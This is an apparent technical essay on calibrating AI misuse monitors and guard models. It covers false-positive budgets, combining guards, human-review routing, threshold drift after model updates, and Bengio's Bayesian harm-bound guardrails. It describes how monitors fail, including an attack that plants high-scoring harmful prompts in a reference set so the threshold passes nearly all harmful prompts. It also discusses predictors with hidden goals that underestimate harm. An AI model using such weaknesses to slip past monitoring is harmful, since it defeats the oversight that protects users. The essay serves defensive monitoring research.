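How well a false positive budget holds on new data depends on the sample used to set the threshold and on how finely the scores are graded. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work, with a budget that allowed 10% of harmless transcripts to be flagged. In one check, they set each threshold on a tenth of the harmless transcripts, measured the false positive rate on the rest, and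 repeated this with 500 random splits. The rate averaged 10.8% to 10.9% for the monitors built from general language models, and about 11% for the guard models on transcripts with attacks planted in tool results.

The slight excess comes from ties. Several harmless transcripts often share the same score, so the threshold has to flag all of them or none. The monitor based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 returned whole numbers from 1 to 10. A threshold of 9 flagged about 14% of harmless transcripts and a threshold of 10 flagged none. Only 10 stayed within the budget, and it caught 55% of the harmful transcripts. The monitor's AUC was about 0.95, so a measure of ranking alone would not have shown the problem. At a budget of 2%, most of the main monitors had no usable threshold in most splits. Reasoning guards have the same problem because their scores are saturated.

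Individual results also varied widely around the averages. In a single split, one monitor's false positive rate was 1.3% and another's was 13.0%. The first was far too strict and caught only 54% of harmful transcripts, compared with 86% at the best threshold within the budget. That part of the test used only 58 harmless transcripts, so the threshold depended on the five or six highest scores. A language model also wrote much of every transcript, so these rates can't be applied to real traffic.

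### Where ranking is enough

Many practitioners conclude that calibration is unnecessary, which is true for one fixed stream of texts and one action. If texts with higher scores are more often violations, the best policy is to block everything above some score, however the operator weighs wrongly blocked texts against missed violations. Recalibration changes the value of that score but not which texts lie above it. The operator can find the threshold by searching labelled data or setting a budget, without calibrated scores.

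A false-alarm budget and a cost rule behave differently when the base rate changes. Suppose the operator thinks a miss is as bad as 111 false alarms, and a wave of attacks raises the share of violations from 0.1% to 1%. Under the budget, the threshold stays at 0.9 because harmless prompts score as before. Under the cost rule, it falls to 0.47 because enough of the texts scoring between 0.47 and 0.9 are now violations to justify blocking them. A budget suits an operator limited by how many complaints the service can tolerate. An operator who cares mainly about the harm done by misses should want the threshold to move, which requires scores that work as probabilities and can be updated to the new base rate.

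### Costs that vary by request

A single threshold assumes that every miss costs the same. In Elkan's card example, refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys a customer, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent more fraud. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $10 payment if the chance of fraud is above 40%, a $100 payment above 15%, and a $1,000 payment above 4%. If the bank's scores ranked payments well but were uncalibrated, it would have to find a separate threshold for every amount. With calibrated probabilities, it could calculate each threshold from the costs and benefits. *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?* (Elkan, 2001) describes methods for cases where costs vary, which estimate both the cost and a well-calibrated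 probability for each example.

Chat services have a similar source of variation. Missing a harmful prompt does almost no harm if the chatbot refuses it anyway. Karne drew eight replies to each request from Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, and counted the request as answered if at least one reply complied. The model answered 340 of the 647 requests in their indirect version and only 12 in their blunt version. If an answered violation is as bad as 100 false alarms, a miss is on average as bad as about 53 false alarms for an indirect request and 2 for a blunt one. The cost rule then gives a threshold of 0.019 for indirect requests and 0.35 for blunt ones. The real gap is probably somewhat different, since a model that complied once in eight replies may not comply in the next one.

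The monitors tended to give higher scores to requests that the model refused than to those it answered. Among the indirect requests, Llama Guard 3 flagged 26% of those the model refused and 4% of those it answered. A single threshold for all prompts therefore catches the largest share of requests where catching them is least useful, because the model already refuses them.

If errors differ in seriousness across only three or four kinds of request, a service can set a separate budget or run a separate labelled search for each kind, which may be less work than calibrating the whole scale. Probabilities become more useful as the number of cases grows, for example when the seriousness of an error depends on the category, the user's age and the tools an agent can use. The scores then have to be calibrated within those groups, since a score that is right on average can be far too low for indirect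 requests.

### Combining two scores

Operators often run more than one guard and need to combine the results. Suppose two guards each give a prompt a calibrated 10% probability of being a violation, on a service where 1% of prompts are violations. Each result multiplies the prior odds of 1/99 by 11. If the guards make errors independently, the odds become 121/99, a 55% chance of a violation. If the second guard is a copy of the first, it adds no evidence and the chance is still 10%. An operator with two uncalibrated scores cannot calculate either probability, and a plain average of the scores mostly reflects the guard whose scores vary more.

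Karne's results suggest that combining monitors often gains little in practice. The most important cases were the 344 requests that Gemma refused when they were blunt but answered in a softer version. When allowed to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the best single monitor let 153 of these requests through. The best pair, with each monitor at its own 1% threshold and either one able to flag, let through 108 but flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts. At that rate, the best single monitor let through 116. When Karne limited each pair to 1% in total, no pair of this kind beat the best single monitor. Averaging the two scores beat it for only one of the 21 pairs, which let through 133. Combining all seven monitors was worse than using the best one alone, with 184 let through.

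Fifteen of the 21 pairs of guards missed the same requests more often than independent mistakes would explain. Calibrating the scores would not have removed that overlap, and an operator who multiplied the evidence as if the guards were independent would have been overconfident. An operator with enough labeled data can fit a combining rule directly to the raw scores. Without that data, an operator can combine calibrated scores, but only if they know how far the guards' mistakes overlap.

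### Sending doubtful cases to review

An operator who adds a third action, such as sending a prompt to a human reviewer, needs two thresholds. Suppose a miss has a loss of 100, a false alarm 1 and a review 0.2, and reviewers are always right. If p is the probability that a prompt is harmful, answering has a lower expected loss than review when 100p is below 0.2, and blocking does when 1 − p is below 0.2. The service should therefore answer prompts with a probability under 0.002, block those above 0.8 and send the rest to a reviewer. This requires the scores to be accurate probabilities at both 0.002 and 0.8. An operator can fill a review queue of a fixed size using only a ranking of the prompts, but can't use that ranking to determine where automatic blocking becomes safe.

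A system for screening videos shows what this involves. Nahin, Askari and colleagues (2026), in *SafeLens*, combined a fast classifier that takes about 0.04 seconds with a slow reasoning model that takes about five. The fast classifier assigns each video to one of seven classes, six kinds of unsafe content and "safe". If its confidence is at least 0.9, its verdict stands, and otherwise the video goes to the slow model. On 644 validation videos, the results for several thresholds were:

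| Routing threshold | Share decided by the fast stage | Accuracy on that share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 92.6% | 87.1% |
| 0.7 | 86.0% | 88.8% |
| 0.8 | 79.5% | 91.2% |
| 0.9 | 67.4% | 94.9% |

Nahin and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.9 after checking calibration. The expected calibration error was 5.4%, and the gap between confidence and accuracy was 3.1 points for scores from 0.9 to 1. They call the choice conservative and safe, but they had also used the validation videos to help select the training data, so the scores may be less accurate on other videos.

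Despite the low ECE, the classifier is overconfident just below the threshold. Subtracting the last row of the table from the one above it shows that verdicts with a confidence between 0.8 and 0.9 were right only about 71% of the time. An operator who trusted the confidence and lowered the threshold to 0.8 to save time would expect about 15% of the additional verdicts to be wrong, but about 29% would be. The table gives the accuracy at each threshold, so an operator who had it would not need to trust the confidence.

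Even with calibrated scores, the slow second-stage model may be no more accurate than the fast one on the videos it receives. As the threshold rose from 0.6 to 0.9, the average time per video rose from 0.41 to 1.7 seconds, while the whole system's average accuracy stayed between 82.0% and 82.9% and was highest at 0.6. The slow model evidently made about as many mistakes on the doubtful videos as the fast one. Nahin and colleagues advise choosing the threshold on validation data because the best setting may vary between deployments. The deferral test of the UNIGUARD guard model supports that advice, since a threshold there sent about three times the planned number of unfamiliar cases to review.

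### Keeping a threshold through a model update

Calibrated scores should let operators keep the same threshold when a model changes, but uncalibrated scores may not. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how far results at a fixed threshold can drift. They studied probes, small classifiers that read a chatbot's internal activations, so replacing the chatbot changes the scores directly. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the chatbot with a related release without changing the probe or threshold.

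In the worst case, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. In an update from one version of Mistral's chat model to another, the probe became too lenient and recall fell from 74% to 37%. The false positive rate at least doubled in ten of 18 comparisons and at least halved in one. Eight of the ten were in a group made up mostly of base models replaced by their chat versions, a larger change than most updates. The other two were among nine updates that mostly went from one chat model to another, though the two groups also differed in how the models received the prompts.

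Shire and Kim rescored stored harmless prompts with the new model and set the threshold again, without calibrating the scores. This brought the false positive rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target in all nine comparisons of the first group. A recalibration map fitted before the update would have been as outdated as the threshold, and refitting it would have required labelled violations as well as harmless prompts. Operators who know when their model changes can therefore keep a false positive rate on target more easily than they can keep probabilities calibrated.

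However, an attacker could tamper with the stored prompts. When Shire and Kim replaced 1% of a 1,000-prompt reference set with harmful prompts that the probe scored highly, the new threshold let through at least 98% of harmful prompts. The threshold is roughly the tenth-highest score in the set, and the ten planted prompts had the ten highest scores.

Calibrated scores help most when the provider refits them for every release. OpenAI implied in 2024 that it would do this, although its guide warns that custom policies may need recalibration. Customers of a hosted service can detect model changes by scoring the same few thousand harmless prompts from their own traffic every week. If the share above the threshold jumps from 1% to 3%, the model has probably changed, and they can set a new threshold the same day.

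## How a score differs from a posterior over a defined harm event

Suppose the operator of the chat service has fitted a recalibration map on the service's own prompts, keeps it up to date, and finds no group of users for whom the scores are miscalibrated. A score of 0.95 then means only that there is a 95% chance that a rater would mark the prompt as a policy violation.

A statement about harm needs a different probability:

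P(harm event | answer given, context, evidence)

The posterior probability that a chatbot's answer leads to an injury is conditioned on what the answer contains, what the service knows about the asker and the conversation, and all the available data on what people do with such answers. A hospital pharmacist and an anonymous user can send the same question about lethal doses and get the same classifier score, though this probability may be very different for the two.

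### Defining the event

To turn "harm" into something that either happens or does not, the operator has to fix four things:

- the outcome, such as a poisoning that needs hospital treatment
- the people it may befall, for instance anyone at all, or anyone except the asker
- the time window, such as a year from the answer
- the comparison with refusing, meaning how likely the outcome would have been if the chatbot had not answered

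Each choice in defining the harm event changes the probability. Counting only deaths lowers it, and counting injuries to the asker raises it for questions that suicidal people send. Without a comparison to what would have happened if the chatbot hadn't answered, the operator would blame the chatbot for poisonings that would have occurred anyway.

A formal version comes from a team led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio at LawZero, a nonprofit that works on AI safety. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, let the system's designers describe a yes-or-no event H in ordinary language. They then measure how much releasing an answer changes the log-odds of H (the logit of its probability). Slightly simplified, the measure is

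Δ = logit P(H | context, do(release the answer)) − logit P(H | context, do(withhold it))

with negative values set to zero. The system withholds the answer if Δ reaches a threshold.

The "do" marks an intervention, so the expression describes what would follow if the system released or withheld this particular answer, with everything else the same. The operator cannot make that comparison from how often answered and refused prompts ended in harm, because the service refuses the prompts that look worst. People who are refused may well hurt more people than those who get answers, even if every refusal reduces harm.

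Bengio and colleagues call the choice of harm event a very difficult normative question and do not say which event to choose. Their measure assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious option. That assumption fails when a parent asks what to do about a child who has just swallowed bleach, and Bengio and colleagues write that such cases need a separate analysis.

### What an answer adds

All the numbers in this illustration are invented. A prompt asks which poisons are hard to detect, and it scores 0.95. The harm event is that the asker poisons somebody within a year and the victim needs hospital treatment. Of every 10,000 people who send the prompt, one means harm, and the rest are novelists, students and the curious. The one who means harm succeeds 2% of the time if the chatbot refuses and 3% of the time if it answers. The risk that the answer adds is

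1/10,000 × (0.03 − 0.02) = 1/1,000,000

An operator who called this prompt "95% likely to be harmful" would overstate the added risk by a factor of 950,000. Refusing a million such prompts would prevent one poisoning and turn away 999,900 people who meant no harm. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad a poisoning is compared with refusing a harmless user, which the cost rule for thresholds can weigh given the right probability.

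Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much of a fever medicine to give a toddler. The question breaks no rule, and the classifier scores it 0.01. One answer in 100 confidently states too large a dose. One in ten parents who get a wrong answer follows it without checking the package, and one in 100 children given the wrong dose needs hospital treatment. That comes to ten hospital cases per million answers. If the chatbot refuses, the parents read the package, and one child per million still needs hospital treatment.

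| | Poison question | Fever question |
|---|---|---|
| Moderation score | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Harm events per million prompts if refused | 2 | 1 |
| Harm events per million prompts if answered | 3 | 10 |
| Added by answering, per million | 1 | 9 |
| Change in log-odds (Δ) | 0.41 | 2.30 |

The fever question adds nine times as much risk but scores about a hundredth as high. The guard model's low score is correct, because neither the question nor a wrong dose breaks the policy. Giving the right dose or telling the parent to read the package would be better than refusing, because either would remove the added risk and still be useful.

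For rare events, the Δ in the last row of the table is close to the logarithm of the ratio between the two risks, so it does not measure how many people get hurt. An answer that raises a risk from one in a billion to ten in a billion also has a Δ of 2.30, though it adds only nine cases per billion. Bengio and colleagues clip very small probabilities to a fixed minimum to avoid infinite log-odds. With a minimum of one in a million, this answer would have a Δ of zero. An operator who wants to prevent as many injuries as possible should use the plain difference between the two risks.

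The score still has some bearing on harm. If s is the calibrated score, the chance of harm after an answer is

P(H) = s × P(H | violation) + (1 − s) × P(H | no violation)

Among prompts that score between 0.5 and 1, the score can change the probability of a violation by at most a factor of two. The probability of harm given a violation may differ a thousandfold between a request for a poison and an insult about a haircut, so no single factor can convert scores into harm probabilities. A severity score without a unit, like Google's, cannot supply the missing probability of harm given a violation.

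### Averaging over hypotheses

The 3% success rate in the poison example was a guess. A Bayesian estimator replaces the guess with several hypotheses about the world and weights them by how well they fit the evidence. It starts with a prior for each hypothesis and updates the priors on data by Bayes' rule. It then averages the hypotheses' harm predictions, using the updated weights:

P(H | evidence) = Σ P(H | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis | evidence)

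Suppose the operator considers three hypotheses about how often would-be poisoners who get the answer succeed. The rates are 2%, 3% and 12%, with priors of 60%, 30% and 10%. Under the 2% hypothesis, the answer adds nothing because the information is easy to find. To get evidence, the operator gives the answer to 100 volunteers, who plan the crime on paper, and experts judge four of the plans workable. The operator assumes that workable plans are as common among the volunteers as successes are among real poisoners.

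| Success rate with the answer | Prior | Chance of 4 in 100 | Prior × chance | Posterior | Harm events per million answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.60 | 0.090 | 0.0541 | 0.512 | 2 |
| 3% | 0.30 | 0.171 | 0.0512 | 0.484 | 3 |
| 12% | 0.10 | 0.004 | 0.0004 | 0.004 | 12 |

Each posterior is the product in the fourth column divided by the sum of that column. The weighted average is 2.5 harm events per million answers, compared with 2 if the chatbot refuses, so the answer adds about 0.5 per million. Before the experiment, the same calculation with the priors gave 1.3 per million.

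Applying Bayes' rule to a classifier score does not by itself give a probability of harm. When an operator combines LLaDA-Guard's score with the prior odds for the service, the result is the posterior probability that a text carries the label "unsafe". The hypotheses in the table are instead about what people manage to do with an answer.

### The most worrying plausible hypothesis

An average can be far below the true rate of harm. If the 12% hypothesis is true, the real rate is 12 harm events per million answers, nearly five times the average. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) look for an upper bound on the true probability of harm rather than an average.

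The problem is like having a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. A vote can go wrong if the correct member is in the minority. The highest harm estimate on the committee can't be lower than the correct member's, so it is a safe upper bound on the probability of harm. In practice some theories are more plausible than others, and the method has to account for that.

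Bengio and colleagues' first result applies when the observations are independent draws from one fixed source. The estimator multiplies each hypothesis's posterior by the probability of harm it predicts, then picks the hypothesis with the largest product. In the example, the products are 1.02, 1.45 and 0.04 per million, so the estimator picks the 3% hypothesis and gives an estimate of 3 harm events per million instead of 2.5. They prove that, after enough observations, the probability of harm predicted by the chosen hypothesis is at least as high as the true probability.

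With enough data, the true hypothesis has the largest posterior. If the estimator picks another hypothesis, that one has a larger product of posterior and predicted harm despite its smaller posterior, so it must predict more harm than the true one. The proof requires a list of distinct hypotheses that includes the true one with a prior above zero. It doesn't establish how many observations are enough. After 100 volunteers the bound could still be wrong, as it would be if the 12% hypothesis were true.

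Real observations are rarely independent, because users learn from one another and the chatbot changes. For dependent observations, Bengio and colleagues rank the hypotheses by posterior and keep each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the total posterior of itself and all higher-ranked hypotheses. The bound is the highest harm estimate among those kept. If α is smaller than δ times the prior of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − δ the bound holds at every point in time.

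In the example, a δ of 5% requires α to be below 0.005 to cover the case in which the 12% hypothesis, which has a prior of 0.1, is true. That hypothesis has a posterior of 0.0036, so an α of 0.0049 excludes it and gives a bound of 3 per million. A δ of 1% requires α to be below 0.001, which keeps the hypothesis in and gives a bound of 12 per million. The same evidence gives an estimate four times as high because the operator wants 99% confidence instead of 95%.

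A cruder bound skips the ranking and divides the largest product by δ times the prior of the true hypothesis. In the example, with a δ of 5% and a prior of 0.1, the bound is about 290 per million. Bengio and colleagues point out that such a bound can exceed 1, in which case it is useless.

The guardrails were tested in a simulated game. A program pulls one of a machine's ten levers on each of up to 25 turns. Each lever has some of ten features, and its average payoff is the number of its features that belong to a hidden set. The machine explodes and ends the game if a payoff exceeds a fixed limit, so the most rewarding levers are also the most dangerous. The program starts with equal priors on all 1,024 possible hidden sets and updates them after every payoff. A guardrail forbids any lever whose estimated chance of an explosion is above a cut-off.

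Over 10,000 games per setting, the guardrail that used the plain posterior average had no explosions at strict cut-offs and many at loose ones. With a small α, the cautious guardrail rejected almost every lever, so explosions were rare and the program earned little. With α near 1, it rejected few levers and explosions were frequent. In between, it did about as well as the plain average, sometimes better and sometimes worse, so the experiment gives no clear reason to prefer it. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio describes the tests as toy settings in which the Bayesian calculation can be exact.

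In another part of the test, the average was also misleading. With a large α, the bound was above the true risk for most levers, but it was usually too low for levers with a true explosion risk of 50%. The overall record looked good because of the safe levers.

Small risks also add up. Even a guardrail that knew the hidden set allowed many explosions at a cut-off of 10%, since 25 turns at 10% each give a 93% chance of at least one. If a chat service accepts an added risk of one in a million per answer and gives ten million such answers a month, it should expect about ten additional harm events a month. The 2026 paper therefore also limits the total risk of everything the system releases. Bengio and colleagues say designers have to check this total separately, because keeping each answer under its own threshold does not guarantee that the total stays within its limit.

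### From Scientist AI to LawZero's predictor

A guardrail for a chatbot or an AI agent would need hypotheses about far more than ten levers. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a system for this called Scientist AI. One part generates theories that explain the available data, and another uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system has no goals of its own. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that an AI agent's proposed action would cause various harms, then allow or block the action according to how much risk people are willing to accept.

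The 2026 paper develops the predictor. In its training data, most sources appear as records of the form "this author wrote that X", and the truth of X is a separate statement, to which the predictor assigns a probability. Applied to moderation, a rater's label would be a record that somebody judged the text to break the policy, and whether an answer to the text led to a poisoning would be another statement with its own probability. A guard model's training merges the two.

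The paper's main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, rather than the error in those probabilities. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it, even behind the guardrail, would raise the log-odds of H by more than the system-wide limit. The bound is the product of the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with a similar training loss and the most that training can increase that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that both are small, because a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way over many questions and nothing in the training rewards that.

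That argument addresses hidden goals. A predictor without them could still put the risk of the fever question at one in a million when it is ten in a million. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes and deliberate misuse from the argument's scope, and they measure harm by the Bayesian posterior, which may be wrong. They leave empirical tests to future work, and they give requirements but no finished algorithm for the step that separates claims from facts. In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the nonprofit LawZero describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee".

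### Collisions as a harm event

Robotics is a simpler case, in which the event is easy to define and happens often enough to count. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a controller for robots that handle objects. Before the robot moves, the controller uses a learned model to predict the consequences of up to 16 candidate movements, up to two seconds ahead. One of the model's outputs is the probability of a collision.

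This probability refers to a defined event, physical contact within a window of at most two seconds. It is conditional on a particular movement, as a chatbot's harm probability would be conditional on a particular answer. The simulator records every contact, so nobody has to judge whether a movement looked dangerous, and anyone with the logs can count how many of the movements given a probability of 0.7 ended in a collision. The only thing missing is a comparison with standing still, the equivalent of refusing, because the model does not subtract the collision risk of staying in place.

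Zhong and colleagues trained the model with and without an additional loss term for calibration. Averaged over three training runs, the results were:

| | AUC | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the calibration loss | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| With the calibration loss | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

The two models rank movements almost equally well, but only the second model's probabilities come close to the observed frequencies. The labels record what happened in the simulation. If they came from raters instead, such a gap could reflect the raters as much as the model.

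The probabilities also depend on how common collisions were in the simulation. Collisions made up about 12% of the examples because Zhong and colleagues deliberately used a badly trained robot to produce failures. In a warehouse where one movement in 1,000 ends in a collision, a score of 0.7 calibrated in the simulation would mean a risk of about 2%, by the same prior-shift formula that applies to guard models. Zhong and colleagues warn that a new building, new lighting or a different robot can also undo the calibration.

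Better calibration also doesn't seem to have made the robot much safer. A separate program with no learned parts vetoes any movement that would break a geometric or mechanical limit, whatever the predicted probability. In simulated tasks, the collision rate was 18% for the robot on its own, 4% with a veto program of this kind, and 3% with the learned predictions added. Removing the calibration loss lowered task success by two points, which is within the noise of the experiment.

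### Checking a probability of one in a million

One batch of 1,000 robot examples contained 114 collisions. At three poisonings per million answers, the chat service would have to follow about 38 million answers for a year to see as many. To measure the added risk, it would also need a comparison group of people whom it refused. Each group would need about 39 million people to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between three and two poisonings per million at the usual 5% significance level. A moderation score is easier to check, because a few hundred ratings are enough to test whether prompts that score 0.95 are violations.

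An absence of incidents is also weak evidence. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much a clean test can show about harmful outputs, which are much more common than injuries. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a chatbot gives harmful outputs to 0.1% of test prompts or to half that many. If 520 prompts produce no harmful output, the likelihood ratio of the higher rate to the lower is 0.77, so a tester who began by thinking the two equally likely should give the higher rate a probability of about 44%. Even 100,000 clean trials cannot halve the odds of a rate against one half as large if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

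Kaur also shows why a better test can be more informative than a larger one. Suppose an attack succeeds against 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones. A single failed attack lowers the odds that the system is dangerous by a factor of nine. At a rate of 0.1%, it would take roughly 4,400 clean ordinary prompts to lower them as much. The attack is informative because its success rate differs so much between the two kinds of system, and it would provide no evidence if it succeeded against 90% of both.

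The operator could similarly check the steps that lead to harm instead of the final outcome. In the fever example, one answer in 100 states too large a dose, so pharmacists who read 2,000 answers should find about 20 errors. A survey could estimate how many parents check the package, and hospital records could show how often an overdose of that size needs treatment. Each of these rates is far higher than one in a million. The final probability is still only as good as the weakest estimate. Multiplying the estimates is also valid only if each rate holds for the people who reach that step, and parents who don't check the package may be more likely to have given a dose already.

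### Priors and missing hypotheses

Two operators with the same evidence can reach different harm probabilities. Suppose a second operator in the poison question gives the 12% hypothesis a prior of 60% and the 2% hypothesis a prior of 10%, the reverse of the first operator's priors. After four workable plans from 100 volunteers, the second operator estimates an added risk of 1.2 per million, compared with the first operator's 0.5. If the experiment had produced 30 workable plans from 1,000 volunteers, their estimates would be closer, at 0.96 and 0.82 per million.

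More data brings the two estimates together, but only on the question the data address. The volunteers provide no evidence about what share of askers mean harm. If that share is one in 1,000 instead of the assumed one in 10,000, both estimates are too low by a factor of ten, and even a million volunteers would not reveal the error.

The true hypothesis may also be missing from the list. Suppose would-be poisoners who get the answer succeed 6% of the time, so the answer adds four harm events per million. As the number of volunteers grows, the posterior concentrates on the listed hypothesis closest to the truth in relative entropy, a measure of how poorly one distribution predicts data from another. Here that is the 3% hypothesis. The estimator then gives an added risk of one per million with near certainty, and the cautious bounds eventually converge on the same hypothesis.

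In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio argues for admitting every explanation that the data do not contradict, which makes such omissions less likely. In the example, listing every success rate from 0% to 100% in one-point steps would have been enough. Hypotheses about why people seek dangerous information and what they do with it are not so easy to list.

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician A. P. Dawid considered a coherent forecaster, one whose probabilities obey the rules of probability and who updates them by Bayes' rule as each outcome arrives. He proved that such a forecaster must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run. This certainty comes from the forecaster's own assumptions, so it is no evidence that the forecasts will match the observed frequencies.

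In the missing-hypothesis example, the forecaster would keep predicting a success rate of about 3% while 6% of the volunteers succeeded. A lasting mismatch of that kind has probability zero under all three listed hypotheses, but Bayes' rule only shifts probability among them, so it never leads the forecaster to drop all three. Someone has to compare the forecasts with the outcomes, as an operator does with a moderation score, and then add a hypothesis or recalibrate. That comparison is hardly possible for an event as rare as a poisoning.

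The outcome data may be incomplete. Bengio and colleagues consider two hypotheses that differ only in whether the data show that harm occurred or that somebody recorded it. As long as the records are right, no amount of data can distinguish them. A chat service that learns of poisonings only from police reports has this problem. If the police miss most poisonings, the posterior describes reported poisonings, even though the operator defined the event as any poisoning.

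### Errors of a neural approximation

Nobody can list and weigh every hypothesis about the world, so a practical system would train a neural network to approximate the posterior. The network's output would also be a learned number between 0 and 1, and could be overconfident for some of the same reasons as a guard model's score. The 2024 paper lists the network's errors as an open problem, including the danger that an AI agent learns to propose actions whose risk the network underestimates.

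In the Scientist AI proposal, Bengio and colleagues partly address the gap between scores and probabilities. Their training objective has a single best solution, the correct probabilities, so a network with more computing power should come closer to it. The 2026 paper explicitly assumes this convergence and acknowledges that, after any finite amount of training, the predictor may be overconfident on some rare questions.

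The assumption also gives the least protection when harms are rare. Bengio and colleagues state it in terms of the difference between the network's probability and the posterior, but their guardrail compares log-odds. Suppose that, for the fever question, the posterior is ten in a million if the chatbot answers and one in a million if it refuses. If the network returns one in a million in both cases, its larger error is nine in a million, which would pass almost any accuracy test. But Δ is then zero instead of 2.30, and the guardrail releases the answer. Bengio and colleagues recommend a conservative threshold to allow for such errors, but no threshold above zero would have blocked the answer. To choose a safe margin, the operator would have to know the size of the network's errors at probabilities near one in a million, and measuring them takes the same millions of outcomes.
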